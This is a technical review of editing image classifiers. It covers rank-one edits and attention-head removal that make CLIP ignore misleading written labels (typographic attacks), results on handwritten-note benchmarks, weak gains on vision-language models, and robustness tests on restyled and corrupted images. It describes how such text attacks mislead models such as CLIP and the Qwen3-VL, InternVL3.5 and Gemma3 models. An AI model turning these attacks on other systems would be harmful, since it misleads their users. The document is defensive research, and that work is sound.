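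Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects with "iPod" handwritten on a piece of paper attached to each. CLIP classified the objects as iPods. The version of CLIP they edited processed images with a ResNet-50.

The edit mapped the word "iPod" to a blank area. In the exemplar, x′ was a picture containing the word, and x was the same picture with a white patch over the word. The researchers made the edit once with a real photograph of a labelled teapot and once with an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted on. Both versions corrected all the errors on the test photographs.

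Fine-tuning the chosen layer and all later ones on the same example also corrected many of the errors, but less reliably. In some cases the fine-tuned model linked the word "iPod" with the class of the object it had trained on, and in some it also did worse on ordinary pictures of iPods. Both effects are expected from training on a single labelled picture. If the picture shows a can opener with the word "iPod" on it, the network can reduce its error by treating the word as a sign of can openers, or by lowering the score for iPods in every picture.

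A perfect score on six objects is limited evidence, because an edit that failed on 39% of household objects would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all six. If the teapot supplied the exemplar, only five objects are new to the edit, and an edit that failed on 45% of household objects would have the same 5% chance of succeeding on all five.

### Whether the correction would reach other words

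The iPod test used the same word on different objects. It shows that the edit did not depend much on what the label was attached to, but it gives almost no evidence about a label that reads "taxi".

The algebra of the rank-one edit suggests that a correction for the word "iPod" could spread to other words but might not fix their effect on the classifier. The correction is the layer's output for blank paper minus its output for "iPod". Suppose the key for a label is the sum of two equal and unrelated parts, one common to all writing and one specific to the word. A label reading "taxi" then receives half of the correction, by the same arithmetic as for snow under a fire truck. But the correction removes what "iPod" added to the output, so it would weaken any general signal that writing is present and leave whatever the layer adds specifically for "taxi". How well the edit works on other words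 therefore depends on whether the layer's output mostly contains the general signal or the word-specific one.

In the can opener version, the exemplar contained typed letters and the test photographs contained handwriting, so the edit carried over from type to the handwriting on those labels. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) later compared artificial and handwritten attacks on a much larger scale and found that they have very similar effects. A pasted word has the same letters as a real label, but a pasted snow texture leaves out much of what snow does to a scene, so moving from synthetic to real pictures is easier for text than for snow.

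Generalising to other languages is harder, and a brand name like "iPod" cannot test this because brand names are usually spelled the same everywhere. If someone edited CLIP to ignore the word "apple", the edit would barely affect a label with the Spanish word "manzana" unless the edited layer already represented the two words by meaning rather than spelling.

### Removing the parts of CLIP that read

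Since 2021, researchers have mostly tried to make CLIP ignore all writing in images, usually by finding the parts of the network that carry information about what is written and switching them off.

Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, divided a CLIP vision transformer into 82,944 components, each a single vector of weights. They removed random groups of components many times and fitted a linear formula that predicts how much each component contributes to the lead of the correct class over the others. They then compared these contributions on 25 pictures with synthetic text and on the same pictures without it. Each component c received the score

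τ(c) = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

where μ, σ² and n are the mean contribution, its variance and the number of pictures, T stands for the pictures with text and R for the ones without. A strongly negative score means that the component does more harm when text is present. They set the 300 components with the most negative scores to zero.

Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on pictures with synthetic text, and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real labels. CLIP had classified 95% of the pictures correctly without any text, so the edit recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to the real labels. The photographs were new, but the real labels carried only four different words: "taxi", "twitter", "EU" and "iPad". Shah and colleagues' test covers more words than the iPod experiment, but it also lacks a separate result for words left out of the edit.

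Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, provide better evidence about new words. They worked with attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, each of which takes information from its own selection of patches. They pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to that area. The share was unusually high for a few heads in the second half of the network. The researchers then went down the ranking, removing a head if doing so improved accuracy on ImageNet pictures with pasted class names, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. A removed head could no longer write to the class token, the vector that CLIP uses for its answer, but it still passed information between patches. The smallest of their five models lost 8 of its 144 heads, and none lost more than about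 a tenth.

Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using the names of 100 ImageNet classes, then tested the models on other vocabularies. Removing the heads raised accuracy by 20 to 29 points on pictures of food with the name of the wrong dish pasted on them. This recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the text in four of the five models, and about half in the other. On pictures of aircraft with the name of the wrong aircraft type, the gains were only 3 to 16 points, which recovered between about a sixth and nearly two-thirds of the loss. Aircraft types look alike, so even a weak remaining influence from the text may be enough to change the answer. Removing the heads therefore helps with words that weren't used to choose them, but the benefit depends a lot on the subject and the model.

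The researchers also tried the method on a version of CLIP specialised in skin lesions. They chose which heads to remove using one collection of medical images and tested on others. On a melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, misleading text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing the heads raised it only to 24.4%.

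### Results on handwritten notes

Researchers usually test these defences on three sets of photographs. RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures with a misleading word on a Post-it note, Disentangling has 180 and PAINT has 110. The sets contain many different objects and words, and researchers normally use other images to choose what to remove.

Two methods from 2026, both by Liu, Ye and colleagues, have the highest scores. The July method, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looks for reading heads by testing random directions in each head's output. A direction counts as text-related if the head attends to the pasted words when the direction is active. Finding the heads took 1,280 images and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The November method, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead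 trains a dictionary of features for each head. One sign of a reading head is that the pictures that activate its features look quite different from one another and share only the presence of text. Both methods then stop information passing from image patches to the class token in the reading heads they find.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over five sizes of CLIP. Defense-Prefix, a method from 2023, keeps the image network unchanged and learns an extra token to put in front of the class names.

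| Defence | No text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix (2023) | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify (2025) | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Random directions (July 2026) | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Trained dictionary, chosen by attention to text (November 2026) | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
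| Trained dictionary, chosen by similarity of pictures (November 2026) | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |

All the defences help on all the test sets, which is good evidence that the corrections carry over to real handwriting and to a wide range of objects. The ranking among them is less certain, because one photograph in PAINT is worth almost a full percentage point and averaging over five models adds no new photographs. The scores for Disentangling also vary between papers. Without a defence, the average is 45.6% in the November paper but works out at 51.3% in the July one. Dyslexify scores 63.7% in the table, while Hufe and colleagues reported an average of 70.7% using more images to choose the heads.

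The November methods do not clearly improve on the July one, which scored higher on three of the four sets with text. Their main advantage is an adaptive version, which blocks a reading head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. On the largest model, this reduced the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4. It also weakened the protection somewhat. For heads chosen by attention to text, average accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 70.8% to 69.4%.

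*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also tested whether two defences work better together. Suppressing text-related features in the last layer raised accuracy on Disentangling from 54% to 79%, and Defense-Prefix alone raised it to 83%. Together they reached 88%. On RTA-100 and PAINT, the combination did no better than the stronger defence alone, so the two seem to correct mostly the same mistakes on those datasets.

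No defence in the table comes close to the perfect result in the iPod test. On RTA-100, CLIP without a defence answered with the written word for 38% of the pictures, averaged over the five models. With the July method, it still did so for 17%. RTA-100 is larger and uses many words and objects, so it gives a better estimate of how well such corrections work on a label that nobody prepared for.

### The cost of not reading

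The iPod edit targeted one word, and CLIP could still read others. The later methods protect against many words because they make CLIP worse at reading in general. Hufe and colleagues measured this by asking CLIP to identify a printed word from a list of candidates. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the list. For one model, it fell from about 66% to 36%. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the modified models for tasks that require reading text.

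CLIP can also be protected without changing its weights. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture and blurred the areas it marked before passing the picture to CLIP. On ImageNet pictures with pasted words, average accuracy was 76.8% with blurring, 72.4% with Dyslexify and 52.3% with no defence. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.3 points of its original level. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas removing heads adds no work after the initial change. But blurring would be a simple alternative to editing for anyone who only wants CLIP to ignore labels, provided the text detector also works on handwriting, which this comparison did not test.

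### Systems built on top of CLIP

Typographic attacks still work on newer systems that combine an image network with a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 real photographs showing hundreds of objects and attack words. According to *Not What You Asked For*, the 99 models they tested lost 26% of their accuracy on average. Systems with a larger language model were less affected, even though they were better at understanding the text.

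Corrections to the image network help these systems much less than they help CLIP itself. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image networks of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families, and asked the models questions about pictures with misleading text. The largest gain was 1.73 percentage points, and one InternVL model improved by only 0.01, though Liu and colleagues describe the gains as substantial.

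The design of these systems probably explains much of the difference. CLIP bases its answer on the class token, so blocking the heads that write text into it removes most of the text's influence. A combined system usually passes the vectors for all the patches to its language model, and the vectors for patches that show a label still contain information about the word. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the whole output of the reading heads, but other parts of the network may still have passed the text along. The language model is also designed to be able to read, and whether the writing matters depends on the question.

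## The large synthetic test: restyled concepts across many classes

Testing on real photographs is slow because someone has to find or take each one. Santurkar and colleagues also built test cases with a program that repaints one concept in photographs that already have a class label. This let them make edits for many concepts and styles, and test each edit on every class that contains the concept. Their 2021 study remains the most direct evidence that an edit made from one class can help others.

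The test used ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene, such as hotel rooms and heliports. All the pictures came from the two datasets' test sets, so the classifiers had not seen them in training.

### Building the test images

Santurkar and colleagues located each concept using two segmentation networks, one trained on COCO and the other on LVIS. Both are collections of photographs in which people outlined the objects. The COCO network recognises 182 concepts and the LVIS network 1,230. A pixel counts as part of a concept if the COCO network gives it a probability of at least 80%, or the LVIS network at least 15%. They set both thresholds by looking at the output, and the low one for LVIS probably lets in some wrongly marked regions.

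A picture counts as containing the concept if at least 100 pixels qualify. That is about 0.2% of a standard ImageNet picture, so the restyled part of a test image can be tiny.

A style-transfer network then repaints the marked region to match a sample picture. The researchers chose 14 styles and found three sample pictures for each, such as three wood textures. Processing one style took less than eight hours on a single graphics processor, and each edit took a little over a minute.

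Restyling a concept also shows how much a classifier relies on it. When the program repainted the trees in pictures of three-toed sloths, ResNet-50's accuracy on those pictures fell by more than 30%, while VGG16's fell by less than 5%. Graffiti and autumn colours reduced accuracy more than wood or metal did. Two classifiers with similar overall accuracy can therefore need quite different edits.

For the editing experiments, the researchers kept eight styles: black and white, floral, autumn colours, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden. For each pairing of a concept with a style, such as wooden wheels, they picked one of the style's three textures at random to make the exemplars and used the other two for testing.

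A concept had to meet three conditions to qualify:

- Restyling it had to hurt accuracy in at least three classes.
- It had to appear in at least 20% of the test images of each of those classes.
- Restyling it had to lower accuracy on those images by at least 15%.

These thresholds are low in absolute terms. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a class could qualify with ten pictures of the concept and two additional mistakes.

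Santurkar and colleagues then removed some combinations by hand, dropping a class if the concept overlapped heavily with the object the class names, as "bird" does with "parrot" or "person" with "suit". This is reasonable, but it limits the result to backgrounds, surfaces and parts. An edit that tries to restore an object's identifying features could do much worse.

For the VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, 17 COCO concepts and six LVIS concepts remained, including sky, trees, roads, tables, plates, jackets and wheels. With eight styles, these 23 concepts give up to 184 concept-style pairs.

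### The errors-corrected score

The researchers measured success by the share of mistakes that disappear:

errors corrected = 100% × (N_before − N_after) / N_before

N_before and N_after are the numbers of restyled test images that the classifier gets wrong before and after the edit. If mistakes fall from 50 to 38, the score is 12/50, or 24%. If they rise from 50 to 60, the score is −10/50, or −20%.

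The score allows comparisons between concepts that cause different numbers of mistakes, but it can make a small change look large. If the 50 mistakes came from 500 restyled pictures, a score of 24% would mean that accuracy on those pictures rose from 90% to 92.4%. Twelve pictures are also only 0.024% of the 50,000 in ImageNet's test set.

The edit may also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, by up to the limit of 0.25 percentage points. In one series of VGG16 edits, overall accuracy fell from 73.7% to between about 73.5% and 73.6%, a net loss of very roughly 40 to 90 correctly classified pictures. Whether such an edit is worthwhile depends on how often the restyled concept appears in use. If an edit gains 2.4 points on restyled pictures and loses 0.1 points on all others, it raises overall accuracy only if more than 4% of the pictures contain the restyled concept.

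The score also uses net counts, so new errors offset corrections. A fall from 50 mistakes to 38 could mean 12 corrections and no new errors, or 20 corrections and 8 new errors.

The published average scores can also mislead because they weight every pair of concept and style equally, whether it has five mistakes or 200. If one edit reduces 200 mistakes to 140 and another raises five to eight, their scores are 30% and −60%. The average is −15%, even though the total number of mistakes fell by more than a quarter. This matters most for negative averages, which a few pairs with few mistakes could produce.

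### Results for the target class and for other classes

Santurkar and colleagues tested VGG16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and VGG16 and the smaller ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used either three or ten exemplars, all from the target class. They compared the rank-one edit with local fine-tuning of one layer and global fine-tuning of that layer and all later ones.

Both editing and fine-tuning corrected mistakes on new pictures of the target class, including pictures with the two held-out textures. A researcher who tested only the target class would conclude that both approaches generalise.

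Outside the target class, editing also corrected mistakes, often more than 20% of them, and some of this gain carried over to the held-out textures. Fine-tuning usually gave no benefit there and often added mistakes. The pattern was the same with three and ten exemplars, and on all four networks.

The table shows the approximate size of the effect, based on the published charts. Each figure is the highest average for other classes, using COCO concepts, across the charted range of accuracy losses. That range extends somewhat beyond the 0.25-point limit, so the figures slightly overstate the method's performance.

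| Network | Accuracy before editing | Errors corrected in other classes, same texture | Errors corrected in other classes, held-out textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 73.7% | about 25% | about 20% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.8% | about 20% | about 12% |
| VGG16, Places365 | 54.0% | about 35% | about 20% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 54.2% | about 40% | about 20% |

Even at its best, editing left most of the mistakes in other classes uncorrected, and about four-fifths or more of them when the texture was also new. For VGG16 on ImageNet, editing corrected at best around 60% of the mistakes in the target class, on average. The drop from 60% in the target class to 25% in other classes fits the idea that the exemplars' keys contain features of the target class as well as of the restyled concept, so other classes receive only part of the correction.

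In one case, the program replaced grass with snow, and the exemplars were pictures of English springers, a breed of spaniel. On other classes, the VGG16 edit corrected about four and a half mistakes for every new one it caused. For instance, it corrected the network's labelling of a snowy croquet ball as an acorn, but made the network mislabel a unicycle as a mountain bike. Fine-tuning caused more than three new mistakes for every one it corrected.

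Results also varied a lot between concepts. When Santurkar and colleagues broke down the scores for other classes by COCO concept, the averages for the two methods ranged from about −60% to 40%. So even if the average gain is 20%, a user can't expect roughly that gain from the next edit.

Editing helped other classes more in deeper layers, while local fine-tuning tended to harm them more there. The harm is plausible because features near the end of the network relate more directly to the classes, so fine-tuning them can easily link the new texture to the target class's label. Additional exemplars helped editing on all classes but helped fine-tuning only on the target class, which makes sense if every additional picture has the same label.

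### How the researchers chose the settings

The edit itself needs only a few exemplars from one class, but the researchers used more data to choose its settings. They chose the layer, step size and number of steps using 30% of the restyled pictures, which included correctly labelled pictures from other classes. For VGG16, they searched four layers and five combinations of step size and number of steps, or 20 settings in all. For the ResNets, they searched 15.

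The labelled pictures from other classes could influence the edit only through the choice among 20 settings. That choice conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits, far too little to teach a network to recognise fire trucks and scooters on snow. The pictures used for scoring were also separate, so the scores should be a fair estimate of performance on new pictures of the same classes, provided the user can choose the settings in the same way.

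Someone with only three exemplars cannot do that. They would have to guess the settings, and some of the 20 would presumably help only the target class. The search also used the same classes as the final test, so it does not show whether settings chosen on one group of classes work on another.

The search could use very little data. An ImageNet concept needs at least three classes with ten pictures each, or 30 pictures, and about nine of those would go towards choosing the settings. The remaining 21 might contain only about four mistakes caused by restyling, so correcting one more would move the score by 25 points. Most concepts, such as sky or trees, appear in many more pictures. Still, the score for a single pair can be very noisy, so the averages are more trustworthy.

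Randomness in the search for the edit adds to this noise. Brown and colleagues reused the test cases in 2023 and found that the accuracy of a rank-one edit could vary substantially with its random starting point. They ran each edit about ten times and kept the best result.

The comparison with fine-tuning is the best defence of the 2021 result. For fine-tuning, Santurkar and colleagues chose from the same layers and the same number of settings as for editing, using the same 30% of the pictures, but fine-tuning still failed on other classes. The way they chose the settings therefore cannot by itself explain why editing did better.

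Fine-tuning's negative scores are slightly odd, since a small enough step size would have left the network almost unchanged and scored close to zero. Perhaps gains on the target class outweighed the damage elsewhere during the search, or there were too few pictures to detect that damage. Either way, fine-tuning's failure to improve other classes is more informative than the size of its negative scores.

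The two tests on real photographs provide some evidence that the settings can transfer. The researchers used 20,000 steps, a step size of 0.0001 and the last convolutional layer they considered for both tests. They report that tuning on the real photographs would have given similar results. A user could start from these values without more labelled pictures.

However, Yang and colleagues found that the best layer varies, so the same values may not suit other faults. Default settings make the method usable with a few exemplars, but they do not guarantee the scores in the table.

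A fairer test of data efficiency would also fine-tune on the restyled pictures used to choose the settings. The 2021 comparison does not show that editing would still outperform fine-tuning then.

Santurkar and colleagues write in their abstract that the method requires "virtually no additional data collection". The criticism weakens this claim less than it weakens the claim about a few exemplars. The pictures used to choose the settings were repainted copies of photographs that already had labels, so anyone with a labelled dataset and a suitable style can make more without taking new photographs. But the approach won't work for a user who has only the finished classifier and a single picture.

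### Edits excluded for costing too much accuracy

The researchers considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25 percentage points. If no setting qualified for a pair, they did not make the edit. The reported scores therefore cover only edits that met this limit, and a user who did not apply it could reduce accuracy further.

This barely weakens the comparison between methods, because fine-tuning faced the same limit. The researchers also charted the scores at other levels of accuracy loss, from about 0.1 to as much as 0.6 points on some networks, so the result does not depend on one cut-off. The limit would lower the absolute scores if the averages count pairs without an acceptable edit as zero, and raise them if the averages leave those pairs out.

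### What editing knew that fine-tuning did not

Editing used both the original and the restyled picture from each exemplar, and was meant to make the restyled picture produce the original's features. Fine-tuning used the restyled picture and its class label.

The original picture contains much more information than the label. In the last convolutions of VGG16, it supplies 100,352 target values, one for each of 512 features at each of 14 × 14 positions. A label picks one of 1,000 classes, which is at most about 10 bits. The features also show what the network should have computed where the road used to be, whereas the label only gives the correct class for the whole picture.

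If the network already classifies a restyled exemplar correctly, it can learn even less from the label. Santurkar and colleagues show five restyled exemplars of springers on snow, and VGG16 classified four of them correctly before any change. Fine-tuning on those four could do little except make the network more confident that they showed springers. Editing could still use the difference between the features for grass and for snow.

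The comparison is still relevant to users, because making an exemplar by restyling always starts from an original picture, so they already have the information that editing uses. But the comparison varies both what the network learns from and how freely its weights can move, so by itself it cannot show that the edit generalises because it is restricted to rank one.

The version without the rank limit learned from the same pairs of pictures but corrected significantly fewer mistakes, both on the target class and on others. Access to the original picture therefore does not explain the whole advantage.

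Learning from features instead of labels may explain why editing does less harm to other classes. On the published charts, the averages for edits without the rank limit seldom fall far below zero on other classes. In the comparison with fine-tuning, the worst averages reach about −20% on some networks. This would fit the idea that learning from features prevents much of the damage, while the rank limit increases the gain. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and the methods also used different optimisers and numbers of steps, with at least 10,000 steps for editing and at most 800 for fine-tuning. The researchers checked that the best fine-tuning settings lay inside the range they had searched, so more steps would probably not have changed the result.

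Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on the pairs, training either one layer or every layer up to a chosen depth to match the original features. From these experiments and their low-rank update without the key statistics, they concluded that much of the rank-one edit's effectiveness comes from the limit on rank. This supports restricting the weight change, but gives less reason to use the particular direction that the associative-memory theory recommends.

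### Traces of the repainting program

The same program painted the exemplars and the test images, including those with held-out textures. An edit may therefore score well partly by cancelling out the program's traces, such as unnatural edges or a characteristic grain, and the held-out textures do not rule this out.

Repainting a region with graffiti caused more mistakes than repainting it with wood, even though the unnatural edges were in the same places, so the classifiers must also respond to the texture itself. Some of the mistakes could still come from traces of the repainting, such as these edges, and those mistakes might be the easiest to correct.

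Two further tests would measure this directly. A researcher could repaint a road with ordinary asphalt and count the mistakes that repainting causes even when the style stays much the same. They could also make an edit using wooden wheels and test it on wheels covered in graffiti. If the edit corrected nearly as many mistakes on the graffiti-covered wheels as on wooden ones, it would probably be responding to the repainting instead of the wood.

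The photographs of vehicles on real snow are the strongest available evidence that an edit does more than teach the classifier to ignore traces of repainting, because the edit helped even though these photographs contain no such traces. However, that result covers only one concept and one style. Snow on roads is also common, whereas few users will need a classifier to recognise furry tables or floral mountains. For most of the concept-style pairs, the scores measure how well an edit generalises among artificial pictures, and the size of the benefit on real ones is unknown.

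### Reuse of the test cases

Santurkar and colleagues published their code, segmentations and style pictures, and their program also accepts new style pictures. Brown and colleagues used this material to build 136 editing datasets from 17 COCO concepts and eight styles. They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, using their own implementation of the rank-one edit.

Their study does not repeat the central comparison, because their editing images came from all the eligible classes. Their two new methods were a low-rank update without key statistics, and fine-tuning a single layer and then mixing its new weights with the old ones. They wrote that it would be interesting to know whether these methods also carry over to classes absent from the editing set.

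## Edited models on corrupted and shifted images

The restyled pictures in the 2021 tests were sharp and clean, but pictures in everyday use are often blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. On such pictures, the correction can stop working, or the edit can make the classifier more fragile on those unrelated to the edit. The 2023 workshop study by Brown and colleagues remains the most direct test of both problems.

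The experiments used 136 pairs of concept and style to edit a VGG16 network and a vision transformer. The results were measured under 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, for a total of 95 conditions. The 19 kinds are the 15 in the main ImageNet-C benchmark and the four extra ones that come with it. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) uses the same 19.

### Two penalties

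Let A(f, S) be the accuracy of a classifier f on a set of images S. Let f be the classifier before the edit and f′ the classifier after it. T is a set of ordinary test images and E a set of images with the restyled concept. T_c and E_c are the same images after a corruption such as blur. Written so that a loss is a positive number, the two measures are:

original-task penalty = A(f, T_c) − A(f′, T_c)

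editing-task penalty = A(f′, E) − A(f′, E_c)

The original-task penalty is the drop in accuracy from the unedited classifier to the edited one on the same corrupted images. If the unedited classifier recognises 45% of blurred ImageNet photographs and the edited one 43%, the penalty is two points. The editing-task penalty is the edited classifier's drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images. If it recognises 60% of vehicles on snow in sharp pictures and 45% in blurred ones, the penalty is 15 points.

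### Losses on the ordinary task

Every method that Brown and colleagues tested made the classifiers less robust at their ordinary task. The rank-one edit reduced robustness less than fine-tuning that changed more of the network, and the size of the reduction also depended on the layer edited. They conclude that "more constrained techniques that modify less of the model" preserve robustness best.

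One would expect this from the training data. The editing pictures are all sharp and show one concept, so when fine-tuning adjusts many layers to fit them, they don't constrain how the network handles noise or blur. An edit with fewer free directions can disturb that handling in fewer ways.

The rank-one edit's formula uses a second-moment matrix C to protect the directions that a layer's keys commonly use, and researchers normally compute C from clean pictures. Noise can produce keys in directions that clean pictures rarely use. The formula penalises changes in those directions only weakly, so an edit that looks harmless on ordinary photographs can do more damage on noisy ones. Including corrupted pictures when computing C would give those directions some protection and would need no labels.

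The original-task penalty also includes any general loss of accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use a measure that separates the two, called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = A(f, shifted images) − β(A(f, ordinary images))

The function β predicts a classifier's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. Researchers fit it to many classifiers trained only on the ordinary data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 73% and accuracy on corrupted images from 45% to 43%. If β falls by one point over that range, the lower ordinary accuracy accounts for one point of the two-point drop on corrupted images, and the other point is a loss of robustness.

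A fair comparison also has to account for how much each edit achieves. An edit that changes nothing has an original-task penalty of zero, and a weak edit will usually have a small one. Brown and colleagues kept the weights that did best on the editing validation set, so their penalties are for edits chosen for success at the editing task. A weaker correction would probably reduce robustness less.

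The effect of layer choice is harder to interpret for broad fine-tuning than for single-layer edits. In one version of fine-tuning, Brown and colleagues trained every layer up to a chosen depth, so choosing a later layer also meant changing more weights. In single-layer edits, only the position of the edited layer varies. A change near the input passes through almost the whole network, which can amplify or dampen it, while a change near the output acts on features closely tied to the classes. Neither position is obviously safer, so a user would have to measure the loss for each candidate layer.

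### A low-rank edit without key statistics

The rank-one edit computes its direction as d = C⁻¹k* and then searches only for the column Λ. Direct low-rank editing, which Brown and colleagues introduced, has no formula for the direction. It writes the new weights as

W′ = W + UVᵀ

where U and V have r columns each and r is a small number. Gradient descent finds both matrices by making the layer's features for the restyled picture match those for the original.

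In the earlier example of a layer with 2,304 by 512 weights, the original rank-one edit has 2,304 free parameters, and the direct version with r = 1 has 2,304 + 512 = 2,816. The direct version therefore has nearly as few free parameters, but only the images used to make the edit determine which inputs it affects.

For one key and a linear layer, we can write the change as abᵀ, where a is a column and bᵀ a row, and the remaining error as e = v* − (W + abᵀ)k*. The derivative of ½|e|² with respect to b is −(aᵀe)k*, so each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of k* to b. If b starts near zero, it ends up almost parallel to k*, which is the direction the rank-one edit would use if it left out C. In the earlier worked example with two inputs, that direction raised the total damage to the old outputs from 0.8 to 1.25.

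In practice an edit has many keys. If the edit also constrains the rest of the picture, as the whole-image version of the 2021 method does, the editing pictures perform part of C's function.

Direct low-rank editing was competitive with the rank-one edit, which suggests that C matters less than the theory implies. Using C minimises the total squared change in a layer's outputs, but a classifier's accuracy changes only when a change is large enough to alter the highest-scoring class. Many small changes can therefore add up to a large squared error without affecting accuracy.

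This conclusion may not hold for edits made with few pictures. Brown and colleagues used an average of about 108 pictures per edit, from about eleven classes. With that many, features specific to one vehicle or background largely average out, and gradient descent can find a good direction without C. With a single picture of a police van, those features don't average out, and C could matter much more.

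Their version of the rank-one edit also differed from the original, because they subtracted the average key before computing the key statistics. The original C is large along the direction of the average key, so it discourages an edit from using that direction. The effect of centring depends on whether it applies to the edited key as well. Suppose that the average key is (3, 0), the keys vary around it equally in both directions with a variance of 1, and the edited key is (3, 1). The average key then receives the following share of the correction:

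| Key statistics | Edit direction | Share for the average key |
|---|---|---|
| No centring, as in the original method | (0.3, 1) | 0.47 |
| Centred statistics, uncentred edited key | (3, 1) | 0.90 |
| Centred statistics and centred edited key | (0, 1) | 0 |

In this example, centring could nearly double the disturbance to a typical input or remove it entirely. The rank-one edit compared with direct low-rank editing is therefore not quite the 2021 method, and the difference could favour either side of the comparison.

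### The missing comparison with the unedited classifier

The editing-task penalty measures how much accuracy the edited classifier loses on the restyled concept when the images are corrupted. It leaves out the unedited classifier's accuracy on the same corrupted images, so it can't show how much of the edit's benefit remains.

The following numbers are invented. An unedited classifier recognises 40% of vehicles on snow in sharp pictures and 30% in blurred ones. After an edit, it recognises 60% and 45%.

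| | Sharp pictures | Blurred pictures | Loss from blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| After the edit | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Gain from the edit | 20 points | 15 points | 5 points |

The editing-task penalty is 15 points, which sounds as if most of a 20-point gain had disappeared. In fact 15 of the 20 points survive. Blur would have cost the unedited classifier 10 points anyway, and only the other five are a loss of the edit's benefit. In general,

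gain on corrupted images = gain on clean images − (loss after the edit − loss before the edit)

Both classifiers in the example lose a quarter of their correct answers. The edited one has the larger penalty because it had more correct answers to lose. Ranking methods by this penalty alone therefore favours weak edits. An edit that did nothing would have a penalty of 10 points and rank above the successful one.

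An edit can also lose its entire benefit when the penalty is small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blur lowers the unedited classifier's accuracy from 40% to 38% and the edited one's from 48% to 38%. The penalty is only 10 points, but the two classifiers are equally accurate on blurred images, so the edit's eight-point gain is lost.

Even large modern networks that have not been edited can lose substantial accuracy on corrupted images. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday change, such as JPEG compression and altered brightness. The models were generally not robust, and the changes also lowered accuracy on tasks that used the models' features.

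Blur also complicates tests on restyled concepts, because it removes fine texture. A heavily blurred wooden wheel may look much like a blurred rubber one, so the restyling may cause fewer mistakes for the edit to correct. Noise could have the opposite effect. Distinguishing these effects from a failure of the edit requires the unedited classifier's score on the same images.

A study of a different kind of weight edit includes the comparison that is missing here. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted faults in image networks, such as reversed colour channels or flipped filters, and measured how well various methods repaired them. Their score is

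recovery = (s_edit − s_def) / (s_ref − s_def)

where s_def is the accuracy with the fault, s_edit the accuracy after the repair, and s_ref the accuracy of the network without the fault. A recovery of 1 means a complete repair, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means that the repair made things worse.

The same formula would work for restyled concepts, since each restyled picture has an original and a program can blur both. In the first invented example, suppose the unedited classifier recognises 70% of the original pictures when they are sharp and 50% when they are blurred. The edit then recovers (60 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 67%, of the accuracy lost to snow in sharp pictures, and (45 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 75%, in blurred ones. By this measure, the edit works slightly better under blur, even though it had a penalty of 15 points.

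Recovery becomes unstable when a fault has lowered accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning all the weights on 500 labelled pictures. In the main test on a vision transformer, this gave a negative median recovery for five of the seven faults, the worst being −0.62. For a later fault that lowered the transformer's accuracy by only about one to three points, the median was −5.05. Fine-tuning therefore lost several times as much accuracy as the fault did, but the loss in points is less extreme than the ratio suggests. Reporting the accuracies alongside the ratio avoids this problem.

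### What the editing sets could not test

Brown and colleagues' editing images overlap slightly with ImageNet-C. This could make an edited classifier look slightly more robust than it is, but the overlap is too small to explain much of the result. A more serious limit is that each editing set mixes classes, so they could not test whether an edit's benefit to other classes survives corruption.

This benefit may be fragile, because the algebra of the rank-one edit shows that a picture from another class may receive only part of the correction. Suppose that a picture needs 40% of the correction to get the right label, and that noise reduces every share by 30%. A police van that received the full correction would still get 70% and be classified correctly, but a scooter that received half would get 35% and be misclassified. These numbers are invented, and noise would not reduce every share equally,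 but corrections that only just succeed on clean pictures have the least margin.

The released test cases would allow a direct test. A researcher could make an edit from police vans alone, corrupt the restyled pictures of the other classes, and run the edited and unedited classifiers on them.

### Mixing the old and edited weights

An edit does not have to be all or nothing. If W holds the old weights and W′ the new ones, a user can choose any point on the line between them:

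W(α) = (1 − α)W + αW′

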